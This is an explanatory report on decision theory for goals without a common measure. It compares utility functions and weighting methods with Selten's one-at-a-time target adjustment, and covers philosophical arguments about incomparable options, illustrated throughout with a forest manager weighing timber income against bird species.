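# Trading off incommensurable goals: utility functions and one-at-a-time goal adjustment

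## What does it mean for goals to lack a common measure?

Two goals are incommensurable when there is no common unit for measuring both. An agent with such goals, whether a person, a firm or a computer program, usually has to act anyway. A surgeon choosing between two hospital posts, for example, may care about her salary and about living near her parents, but have no rate for converting time with them into euros. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have given two different accounts of how such an agent can choose. In one, the agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each option a single number. The agent prefers the option with the higher number, so a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. In the other, the agent sets a target for each goal and raises or lowers one target at a time, without deciding how much of one goal is worth how much of another.

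*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) traces the word "incommensurable" to Greek mathematics, where the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square whose side is 1. The side and the diagonal, which has length √2, are both real numbers, so even the original example did not truly lack a common scale. Aristotle applied the word to value. He suggested that some goods are so different that a single unit such as money might not measure them, although he also hinted that a stipulated currency could serve well enough for "practical purposes". Much of the modern dispute is about how much weight to give a stipulated rate of this kind.

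### A forest with two goals

Suppose a forest manager cares about timber income and the number of bird species in the forest. Income has four levels, numbered 1 to 4 and spaced 10,000 euros apart, and species are counted in steps of 10. Felling more trees raises income but reduces the number of species.

| Income level | Most species the forest can keep | Species lost by the last step up in income |
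|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | – |
| 2 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 30 |

The manager can also do worse than the table on either goal, for instance by felling carelessly and keeping 50 species at level 2.

Income and species are her goal variables, meaning quantities an agent wants more of (or less of, as with fire risk). An option is anything she could choose, which here is a management plan. A pair of numbers describes each plan, so (2,60) means income level 2 and 60 species. She faces a trade-off because, past a certain point, she can get more of one only by accepting less of the other. Chang notes that Isaiah Berlin called values incommensurable just because nobody can fully realise them together. Such conflict makes the choice hard to avoid, but two goals can conflict whether or not they share a unit.

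The last column of the table shows how many species the forest would lose for another 10,000 euros, which an ecologist could check by counting birds. The exchange rate, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is a separate quantity. It is how much of one goal the manager would accept in return for losing a unit of another. She can't learn by counting birds whether 20 species are too many to give up for 10,000 euros.

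She can discard some plans without an exchange rate. The plan (2,60) gives the same income as (2,50) and more species, so (2,50) is a dominated option, meaning that another available option is better on some goal and at least as good on all the others. Discarding every dominated plan leaves (1,70), (2,60), (3,40) and (4,10). Between any two of these, the one with more income has fewer species, so dominance cannot rule out any more plans.

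### Preferences, ties and gaps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's own evaluation of one thing against another. Logicians usually define the related terms using a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. An agent prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent between them when both hold. Its preferences are complete when, for any two options X and Y, at least one of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X holds. They are transitive when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z.

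When completeness fails, the agent has a preference gap, which is a pair of options that it neither ranks nor is indifferent between. From the outside, a gap looks much like indifference, since a manager might shrug in either case when asked to pick between (2,60) and (3,40). But a small bonus added to one plan should make her prefer that plan if she is indifferent, and may not if she has a gap. Philosophers base the small-improvement argument on this difference.

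Gaps have different causes, and the same encyclopedia entry sorts them by how the agent could fill them. Sometimes there is exactly one way. The manager has not read the accounts or thought about the birds, and when she does she will find that she had a view all along. Sometimes she could fill the gap in several ways and nothing yet determines which. And sometimes she cannot fill it because the merits of the options cannot be put on the same footing, as in the entry's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. More homework is likely to help only in the first case.

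Theorists disagree about whether a gap is a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many think that rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but does not require it to have a judgement about every pair. Most of them still make the weaker demand that the agent be able to fill its gaps without violating transitivity or any other condition of rationality.

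An agent that compares options goal by goal can end up with intransitive preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes George Schumm's example of a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. To her, box 1 equals box 2 except for a nicer red ball, box 2 equals box 3 except for a nicer green one, and box 3 equals box 1 except for a nicer blue one. She therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Comparing the boxes one colour at a time produces this cycle because her indifference within each colour is already intransitive. For example, she prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, yet rates both equal to the one in box 3.

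### What the word "incommensurable" covers

Chang counts six uses of "incommensurable" in the philosophy of value and practical reason. For an agent with several goals, it is most important to distinguish goals that have no common unit, goals that take absolute priority over others, and options that cannot be ranked against each other.

Chang recommends using "incommensurable" to mean lacking a common unit. A cardinal scale expresses differences in a unit, as a thermometer or a yardstick does, and two values are incommensurable if no cardinal scale measures both. Euros measure income and a head count measures species, but the manager has no unit of value that measures both 10,000 euros and 20 species. The claim has a weak form, that no single unit measures all values, and a strong form, that no unit measures any two of them. The two forms are equivalent for a manager with only two goals.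 If she also cared about camping fees, she could add those to timber income in euros but would still have no unit that also covered the birds, so only the weak form would be true.

The philosopher James Griffin called absolute priority "trumping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* quotes the definition from his 1986 book, in which one value trumps another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large. A manager for whom species trumped income would choose (1,70) and refuse any sum for the loss of ten species. Griffin's milder version, "discontinuity", adds a threshold. For example, the first 40 species might outrank any income, while the manager trades species above 40 for money in the ordinary way.

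Trumping is close to the opposite of being unable to compare. A manager who puts species first and uses income only to break ties has what economists call a lexicographic preference, because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* explains that under such a preference, no amount of the lesser good offsets a loss of the greater one. She can still rank every pair of plans: (1,70), then (2,60), then (3,40), then (4,10). Both trumping and discontinuity are compatible even with a cardinal measure of the two values.

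Chang distinguishes trumping from a related idea, non-compensation, which can hold in both directions. Someone might offer you a thrilling job in a city far from your friends. If neither exciting work nor friendship can make up for the loss of the other, you lose something irreplaceable whichever you choose. One choice may still be better, all things considered, but non-compensation explains why regret can be reasonable even after a good decision.

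Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Options must also be compared in some respect. The plan (4,10) is better than (1,70) as a source of income, but how the two compare as ways of running the forest, all things considered, is an open question.

Options can sometimes be ranked even when the goals have no common unit. Suppose the forest manager refuses on principle to convert birds into euros. She can still rank (2,60) above (2,50), since dominance needs no conversion. She can also rank (2,60) above (4,10), although neither dominates the other, because she thinks that a forest with ten species left is hardly a forest and that another 20,000 euros does not change this. Her judgement puts a bound on her exchange rate: two levels of income do not make up for the loss of 50 species, starting from 60. But it does not give the rate itself, let alone a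 unit that would carry over to other plans. She might even rank all four plans, say (2,60), (3,40), (1,70), (4,10), and still be unable to state by how much any plan beats the next. Measurement can also be rough, less precise than an exact unit but more informative than a bare ranking. Derek Parfit suggested that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian, though we can make both comparisons.

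Incomparability does imply the lack of a common measure. If two plans could both be measured exactly in a common unit of overall value, one would measure higher or the two would be equal, so they would be comparable.

Somebody could attach the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the manager's ranking, and those numbers would be a utility function even though they record only order. A utility function therefore doesn't require a common unit. It does rule out preference gaps, because one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another, and two options with a preference gap between them are not related in any of these ways.

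Writers use these terms differently. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, imagines an agent that wants both income and love, and calls the two incommensurable when no meaningful mapping leads to "even a single ordinal utility ranking". This is incomparability, a much stronger claim than the lack of a common unit. The encyclopedia entry on incommensurable values applies the word to options that are neither better, worse nor equal. Economists who study targets often call goals "incomparable" when they mean that the agent has no exchange rate between them. This report uses "incommensurable" for goals without a common unit and "incomparable" for options.

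### Two ways to pick a plan

The manager could fix an exchange rate between income and species and maximise the total. If one level of income makes up for the loss of 15 species, the step from level 1 to level 2 is worth taking because it loses only 10, but the step to level 3 is not because it loses 20. She therefore chooses (2,60). Cost-benefit analysis applies the same idea with money as the unit, and utilitarian philosophers have used a fictional unit, the "utile". It is hard to justify the figure of 15, however. Chang gives the example of a government that sets workplace safety standards and has to measure lives saved and the price of equipment on one scale. She argues that if no such scale exists, cost-benefit analysis cannot accurately value what people gain and lose.

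The other answer is to set targets and revise them one at a time. The economist Reinhard Selten first published this theory in German with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, and described it in English in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) as a general model of behaviour that does not optimise. The manager picks an aspiration level, which is a list with one target for each goal, and finds out whether the forest can deliver it. She then moves one target up or down, and repeats the process until she has targets she can meet and cannot raise. In a lecture, *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements* (Selten, 2011), Selten explained that his agent then carries out the plan it has reached, whereas an agent with a utility function would go on to compare that plan with the other undominated options.

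Chang discusses philosophers who think an agent can lack an exchange rate between goals because of the values themselves. On this view, human life or friendship has a status that puts it off the scale on which we price commodities. *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, by the computer scientists Rosenfeld and Kraus, gives more practical reasons: the problem may be too complex for anyone to work out a rate, or the agent may lack the resources to calculate one. They follow Herbert Simon, who in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) considered the simplifications a chooser may deliberately make to bring a problem within its computing capacity. In Selten's experiments, participants ran a simulated monopoly and earned money in proportion to total profit over fifty periods. They had one final goal, and product quality and brand awareness mattered only as means to it,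 so a correct exchange rate between those means existed in principle, but the participants had no way of finding it.

The manager may have no rate for how many euros a species is worth to her because she cannot compute it or because no such number exists, and an argument that holds in one case may fail in the other. A better computer would help only in the first case, where targets are a temporary substitute until she has one.

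### What "stable goals" can mean

People who ask whether an agent keeps its goals may mean different things. If the manager aimed for 60 species last year and aims for 40 this year, she has changed a target. If she starts to care about water quality as well, she has changed her list of goals. If she used to think that a given level of income made up for 15 species and now thinks it makes up for 25, she has changed her rule for weighing one goal against another, though her targets and list may be the same.

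Stability in one of these respects does not guarantee stability in the others. Suppose a gentler logging method lets her keep 50 species at level 3 instead of 40. Her rate is still 15 species per level, and moving up from (2,60) now means losing only 10 species, so she changes her plan to (3,50) under the same rule. A manager who had reached (2,60) by adjusting targets would stay there, because she still could not raise either target without lowering the other. The manager without an exchange rate therefore has the more stable targets this year.

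An agent of the kind Selten describes has no weights to hold constant. In their place, it has a rule for deciding which target to raise first and which to give up when it cannot meet them all. That rule can stay fixed while the targets change every season. Choosing which goals to pursue is separate from both, so in *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, Selten examined how participants selected their goal variables separately from how they adjusted the targets for them.

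Edmonds describes a soldier who has orders to reach a certain place and also wants to survive and to harm the enemy. The place then becomes impossible to reach. Edmonds argues that if we described the soldier's goals with a utility function, we would have to say that the usefulness of getting there has changed, whereas it is more natural to say that he has dropped one goal and taken up another. A defender of utility functions could reply that the soldier may value reaching the place as much as ever, and that his options have changed instead. Edmonds does not consider this reply at length.

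## How does a utility function trade one goal off against another?

Economists usually start from an agent's preferences and then look for numbers that fit them. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat preferences as answers to an imagined questionnaire. For every pair of options, the agent says that she prefers the first, prefers the second, or finds them equally desirable. They assume that she answers every question, which makes her preferences complete, and that her answers are transitive. A utility function u represents her preferences if, for every pair of options,

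x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

When there are finitely many options, such a function always exists. We can construct one by giving a 1 to the options the agent likes least, a 2 to the least liked of the rest, and so on. For the forest manager's ranking of (2,60), (3,40), (1,70) and (4,10), this gives the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, as before. The numbers 900, 12, 11 and −5 would work equally well because only the order matters, so economists call such a function ordinal.

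The manager does not need to have any such number in her head. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who buys three apples and four oranges when she could have afforded five apples and two oranges. An economist assigns the first bundle a higher number "without claiming to measure any inner sensation". The fact that people do not feel utilities is therefore no objection to utility functions, though a better objection is that people's preferences may not meet the conditions.

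Osborne and Rubinstein tested transitivity with a questionnaire of 36 questions, one for each pair of nine holiday packages. Only 15% of about 1,300 responses had no violations. A quarter of the participants violated transitivity among three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The questionnaire was deliberately long and exhausting, so these figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are when a choice matters to them. Many of the consistent responses fitted a simple rule, such as comparing only the prices.

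An agent with several goals could build her preferences from a ranking for each goal. She might count one plan as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every goal. This rule is transitive but leaves preference gaps, which no single utility function can represent, although some theorists use a set of functions instead. Or she might go by the majority of her goals. Suppose three plans rank A, B, C on income, B, C, A on species, and C, A, B on water quality. Then A is better than B on two of the three goals, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two, so her preferences form a cycle. Giving each plan a single score avoids both gaps and cycles, since the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive.

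### Choices under risk

An ordinal function is not enough when the manager is unsure what a plan will lead to. Suppose one plan leads to (2,60) after a mild winter, but to (4,10) if storms bring down most of the trees and she sells the timber. To compare this plan with one that is sure to lead to (3,40), she needs more than a ranking of the three outcomes.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which conditions are sufficient. The agent now has preferences over lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. These preferences must again be complete and transitive, and they must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence means that if she prefers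 A to B, then for any C and any p above zero, she prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise.

If her preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function u such that she prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so let u(2,60) = 1 and u(4,10) = 0. If she is indifferent between (3,40) for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of (2,60) and a 20% chance of (4,10), then u(3,40) = 0.8. When the chance of a mild winter is 70%, the risky plan has an expected utility of 0.7, which is less than 0.8, so she prefers the certain (3,40).

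We can now compare the sizes of differences in utility. The step from (3,40) up to (2,60) is a quarter as large as the step from (4,10) up to (3,40), and this remains true if we change the zero and the unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But the numbers come from the gambles she would accept. If she dislikes risk as such, that dislike affects the numbers too, so they need not measure how good each plan is. Defenders of the four conditions often argue that traders could use a money pump to exploit an agent who breaks them.

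### Adding up the goals

The manager cannot learn from either result how many species an income step is worth. She also needs a practical way to score plans when there are hundreds of them. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed one in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, set out its simplest form, the additive model:

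v(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of goal i that the option delivers, and vᵢ converts this amount into a score between 0, for the worst level under consideration, and 1, for the best. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. Decision analysts often call v a "value function" and reserve "utility" for choices under risk, but v is a utility function in the broad sense because it gives each option one number.

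Adding up separate scores only makes sense if the goals do not interact. The first condition is mutual preferential independence. When options differ on only some of the goals, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on the levels of the other goals. Sun and colleagues add difference independence, which means that how much an improvement on one goal matters must not depend on the levels of the others. For example, going from 20 species to 30 would have to matter as much to the manager at income level 1 as at level 4. This might not hold if she would have to sell the forest to a developer at level 1.

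*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives an example that violates preferential independence. Someone prefers to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and prefers not to wear one otherwise. In an additive model, wearing the raincoat adds the same amount to the score in both cases. That amount would have to be positive in the rain and negative otherwise, so no weight works. Wellman and Doyle suggest replacing the goal with a more basic one, such as staying dry, which she wants in any weather. Whether an additive model works can therefore depend on which goals are listed.

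Neither a list of goals alone nor dominance can rank two plans when each achieves a goal the other misses. Wellman and Doyle, who studied AI planning programs, proposed adding information about how strongly the agent prefers each goal and how the goals interact.

### The exchange rate and the forest

In a utility function, the strength of one goal relative to another appears as an exchange rate. The marginal utility of a goal is how much the score rises per unit for a small increase in that goal. Suppose the manager gains a little income and loses just enough species to leave her score unchanged. The gain and the loss in score must then be equal:

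marginal utility of income × income gained = marginal utility of species × species lost

Dividing both sides by the income gained and by the marginal utility of species gives

species lost per unit of income gained = marginal utility of income ÷ marginal utility of species.

This ratio is her exchange rate. Any smooth rescaling of the scores that preserves their order, such as doubling them all, multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. The exchange rate is therefore a fact about her preferences, even when only the order of the utilities is meaningful.

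The simplest score for the forest is

score = w × income level + species,

where w is the number of species that one step up in income is worth. The marginal utility of income is w and that of species is 1, so the exchange rate is w everywhere. The table gives the score of each undominated plan for four values of w.

| Plan | w = 5 | w = 15 | w = 25 | w = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,70) | **75** | 85 | 95 | 105 |
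| (2,60) | 70 | **90** | 110 | 130 |
| (3,40) | 55 | 85 | **115** | 145 |
| (4,10) | 30 | 70 | 110 | **150** |

The step from level 1 to level 2 loses 10 species, so it raises the score only if w is above 10. The next two steps lose 20 and 30 species. The best plan is therefore (1,70) when w is below 10, (2,60) between 10 and 20, (3,40) between 20 and 30, and (4,10) above 30. At exactly 10, 20 or 30, two neighbouring plans tie. In the same forest, the manager could end up with 70 species or 10, depending only on w.

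However, she doesn't need to know w exactly. If she is sure that it lies between 12 and 18, she can choose (2,60). Her rankings can also narrow the range of w. If a manager ranks the plans (2,60), (3,40), (1,70), (4,10) and her rate is constant, her w must be between 15 and 20. She prefers (3,40) to (1,70) only if two income steps are worth more than 30 species, and (2,60) to (3,40) only if one step is worth less than 20. Some rankings fit no constant rate. Preferring (1,70) to (3,40) requires a w below 15, and preferring (3,40) to (2,60) requires a w above 20, so a manager with both preferences needs a more complicated function.

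Exchange rates often vary with how much of each goal the agent already has. If the manager's score were income level multiplied by species, she would give up to 35 of 70 species to go from level 1 to level 2, but only up to 10 of 40 to go from level 3 to level 4. This function is equivalent to an additive one, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing how the options are ranked. The exchange rate can therefore vary in an additive model, as long as the goals do not interact.

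In two of Wang's examples, the calculation is easy but choosing the weights is hard. The first is self-driving cars, whose planning software scores each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios, and Wang says nobody claims the results are a defensible ethical judgement about risk. The second is the allocation of donated livers, where one possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Once the penalty is set, every allocation follows automatically. Researchers simulated hundreds of such rules, identified the undominated ones, and left policymakers to choose among them.

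### How analysts find the weights

To use the additive model, an analyst has to know how much a given change in income is worth to the manager compared with a given change in species. If the analyst just asks her to rate the importance of income and species, it isn't clear what she would be rating, because the question doesn't specify how much either one changes.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, describe two methods based on comparing changes. In swing weighting, the manager imagines a plan with everything at its worst level, here (1,10). She picks the goal she would most like to move to its best level, gives that swing 100 points, and gives the other swing fewer. Suppose she gives 100 points to the swing from 10 to 70 species and 75 to the swing from income level 1 to level 4. Three income steps are then worth 75% of 60 species,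 or 45 species, so w is 15.

The second method, the trade-off procedure, uses indifference questions. The analyst describes the plan (4,10) and asks how many species a plan at income level 1 would need to be equally good. If the manager answers 55, then 4w + 10 = w + 55, so w is again 15.

Swing weights have to change when the range of options changes. Suppose only (1,70) and (2,60) remain available. The income swing is now one step, worth 15 species, and the species swing is 10 species. Income should therefore get 100 points and species about 67, even though the manager's exchange rate hasn't changed. If she kept her old points, she would be treating 10 species as worth more than an income step and would choose the plan she values less.

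People adjust their weights to an attribute's range less than they should. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found this for both methods they tested. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. Direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range at all in the way the theory requires, while swing weights and trade-off answers responded too little. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports Fischer's results on an index from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment) as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs.

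Monat uses a choice of car to show how failing to adjust weights to the range of the options can change a decision. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the analyst stretches this $200 range over the whole scale from 0 to 10 and leaves the weights alone, the cheapest car wins, although the most expensive one is better on everything else. Full adjustment would reduce the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car would win. Monat argues for a different method, in which the ends of each scale are the best and worst values the buyer can imagine. He chose the example to make the error conspicuous, and he accepts that in many cases too little adjustment does not change the decision.

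Even when the range stays the same, the wording of the indifference questions can change the weights. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people in six European countries to compare flats by rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops, using two versions of the trade-off procedure with each person. In one, people adjusted the attribute they considered most important until the change was worth as much as the full range of each of the others. In the other, they adjusted each of the other attributes until the change was worth as much as the full range of the least important one. Someone with settled exchange rates would get the same weights from both versions.

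The middle attribute's average weight was 0.272 in the first version and 0.331 in the second, while the most important attribute's fell from 0.592 to 0.553. Sun and colleagues put the difference down to anchoring, a tendency to start from a given value and not move far enough from it. In both versions people adjusted upwards from the worst level, and stopping too soon makes the attribute they are adjusting look more valuable. One participant's first two answers implied that the full range in distance to the shops was worth 0.6 of the full range in commuting, but the same person's direct comparison of the two implied 0.5.

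Dividing the averages shows that the middle attribute was worth about 46% as much as the top one in the first version and 60% in the second, a rise of nearly a third. A similar shift could move the forest manager's w from 17 to 22, and her choice from (2,60) to (3,40). Sun and colleagues also simulated sets of five undominated flats and ranked them with each participant's two sets of weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings, so roughly one or two of the ten pairs of flats changed order.

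Sun and colleagues recommend combining both versions, which gives the top and middle attributes weights between the two extremes. This may well reduce the bias, but an intermediate weight isn't necessarily closer to what a person really wants, and the study had no independent measure of that.

The choice of weighting method sometimes affects decisions less than it affects weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen had 407 people, mostly students, compare three jobs of their own choosing using five weighting methods. For 69% of them, the same job came first under all five methods, and for 56% the whole ranking was the same. This is fairly reassuring, although the results had limited room to differ, because there were only three jobs and their ratings stayed the same throughout. People also gave rather crude numbers: in swing weighting, 62% used only multiples of ten. The researchers suspect that some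 participants were expressing an order of importance rather than a ratio.

These results fit two accounts of how people answer such questions. A person may already have an exchange rate and report it with some error, in which case better questions should bring her answers closer to it. Or she may have had no rate until the analyst asked, and made one up under the influence of the question. Sun and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in favour of the second account, but we cannot tell from inconsistent answers alone which is right.

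### A complete ranking with no utility function

An agent can also have complete and transitive preferences that no exchange rate describes. The manager with a lexicographic preference always puts species first, but she still has a utility function if she counts species in whole numbers and income in four levels. The forest score with any w below one third represents her preferences, because even the largest income gain, three steps, is then worth less than one species. Osborne and Rubinstein make the same point with a cinema of 2,000 seats. A customer who wants to sit as far back as possible, and as far left as possible within a row, can assign the seats utilities from 1 to 2,000.

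The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that this fails when the first goal varies continuously. Suppose the manager cares first about the area of old woodland, which can be any real number of hectares, and only then about income, which has two levels, 1 and 2. She can compare any two plans, and her preferences are transitive, but no real-valued utility function represents them. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short proof.

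Suppose such a function u exists. For every area a, she prefers (a,2) to (a,1), so u(a,2) is greater than u(a,1) and there is an interval between the two numbers. For any larger area b, she prefers even (b,1) to (a,2), so the interval for b lies entirely above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains at least one rational number, which is a ratio of whole numbers, so each area can be assigned a different rational number. But a list (first, second, third and so on) can include every rational number, while mathematicians have proved that no such list can include every real number. There are therefore too many areas for each to have its own rational number, so u cannot exist.

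The missing condition is continuity, in a form that applies to options without risk. Suppose two sequences of options each approach a limit. If the agent finds each option in the first sequence at least as good as the matching option in the second, she must also find the first limit at least as good as the second. The manager violates this condition. She prefers 100.1 hectares with income level 1 to 100 hectares with level 2, and the same holds with 100.01 hectares, 100.001 and so on in place of 100.1. But at exactly 100 hectares, she prefers level 2 to level 1. Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over quantities of this kind have a utility function, and Dean gives a simplified proof.

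Completeness is therefore necessary for a utility function but not sufficient, even together with transitivity. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises the finance textbook writers Fama and Miller for claiming that the two conditions are enough. Rizza shows that the lexicographic order of the plane does have utility functions if their values can come from a number system larger than the real numbers. In a system with infinitely small quantities, for instance, the manager could give income an infinitely small weight, which would break ties between equal areas of woodland but never outweigh a difference in area.

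## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equal?

A utility function can only describe an agent with complete preferences. The best-known argument that a sensible agent might have incomplete preferences dates from the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on incommensurable values, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who later helped develop the additive model. These versions were about what a person prefers, while a similar argument by the philosopher Joseph Raz in 1986 was about how good the options are.

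### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the forest manager compares (3,40) with (1,70). She has read the accounts and the bird surveys, and she judges that neither plan is better. An adviser then asks her about (3,50). The forest cannot deliver this plan, since it keeps at most 40 species at income level 3, but she can still say how it would compare. She finds it better than (3,40), but still not better than (1,70). The argument then runs as follows:

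1. Neither (3,40) nor (1,70) is better than the other.
2. (3,50) is better than (3,40).
3. (3,50) is not better than (1,70).
4. Therefore, (3,40) and (1,70) are not equally good.

Suppose that (3,40) and (1,70) were equally good. Anything better than (3,40) would then also be better than (1,70), so (3,50) would be better than (1,70), which contradicts step 3.

Step 2 holds because (3,50) dominates (3,40). In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle behind this step, Strong Pareto, against recent counterexamples. In step 3, the manager differs from someone with an exact exchange rate. If one income step were worth exactly 15 species to her, (3,40) and (1,70) would both score 85, and (3,50) would score 95 and win. Suppose instead that she considers any rate from 8 to 18 reasonable. Then (3,40) beats (1,70) only at rates above 15, and (3,50) beats it only at rates above 10,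 so neither beats it at every reasonable rate.

Raz's example is a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. In Chang's version, the improvement is an extra ten dollars in the clarinettist's salary, which hardly seems enough to decide which career is better.

Other writers have argued for the same conclusion more directly. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set is larger, one varies the conditions more carefully, and one supports a generalisation of wider scope. Keynes thought there was no answer to which generalisation was most probable. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl call this a trade-off argument in *The case for comparability* (2023): nothing favours one way of weighing the dimensions over the others, so no comparison holds. They think the small-improvement argument may be more persuasive,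 because it gives a separate reason for denying that the options are equal.

The argument works only if both "better" and "equally good" are transitive. This is a common assumption about value, but people's preferences may violate it. The buyer of Christmas ornaments, for example, had intransitive indifference within each colour. A manager like her could be indifferent between (1,70) and each of the other two plans and still prefer (3,50) to (3,40). Her answers would then reflect intransitive indifference rather than a preference gap.

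### Is one plan better without her knowing it?

Epistemicists reply that one of the three ordinary relations holds between the plans, but the manager does not know which. Suppose the correct rate is 12. Then (3,40) scores 76, (1,70) scores 82 and (3,50) scores 86. Steps 1 and 3 are false, because (1,70) is better than (3,40) and (3,50) is better than (1,70). A manager who knew only that the rate was between 8 and 18 would still hesitate over both comparisons. Epistemicists think she wrongly concludes that neither plan is better because she cannot tell which one is.

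Wang argues that ignorance does not explain every hard choice, using Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard. But an epistemicist can reply that the student still would not know how much each consequence matters. Wang disagrees with epistemicism, which he calls a minority position, but does not try to refute it.

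A hidden rate is more plausible as a fact about how good the plans are than as a fact about what the manager prefers. If nothing she would say or do, even after long reflection, fits a rate of 12 better than a rate of 13, it is hard to see what would make 12 *her* rate.

### Is "better" vague?

The philosopher John Broome and others think that "better" is vague in the same way as "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs does not settle the matter. On this view, (3,40) is either better than (1,70), worse than it or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. "Neither is better" is then indeterminate rather than true, so step 1 fails. The encyclopedia entry notes that an advantage of this view is its simplicity. Everyone already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we do not need a more mysterious explanation.

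Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. In a series of plans at income level 3 with more and more species, the plan with 10 species is clearly worse than (1,70), and the plan with 70 is clearly better. Those who believe in incomparability think there is a zone in between where neither plan is better. But "better" is vague, so this zone should have no sharp upper boundary. For example, it might be indeterminate whether (3,53) is better than (1,70), although (1,70) is definitely not better than (3,53).

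Here Broome uses his "collapsing principle", which Dorr and colleagues word as follows: if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. It follows that (3,53) is better, so it is not a borderline case. The zone would therefore need sharp edges, but the boundaries of a vague word are not sharp, so Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

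However, Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample to this principle, even though they share Broome's conclusion. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and at some point it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze, so the principle implies that it is. But the statue is also not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, so by the same reasoning they are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include only some of the crown, which is absurd. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious. "Better" may still be vague in the hard cases, but Broome's argument does not prove that it is vague in all of them.

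### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend a general principle about comparative words, which they call Comparability. If two things can be assessed for how good, healthy or funny they are, then one is at least as good, healthy or funny as the other. They support this principle with inferences that people ordinarily accept. For example, from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", most people would infer that Kyle's is better. If the papers could be incomparable, this inference would be invalid, because Taylor's paper could fail to be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better.

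Dorr and colleagues test whether speakers take it for granted that any two things they compare can be ranked. Their example is "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−". If comparing the papers presupposed that they could be ranked, the sentence should sound odd to someone who doubts that they can be, but it does not.

Their other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, then x is better than y. Suppose that (3,50) is a good plan, (3,40) is not, and (1,70) is incomparable with both. If (1,70) is good, it is better than (3,40), and if it is not good, (3,50) is better than it. So (1,70) cannot be incomparable with both.

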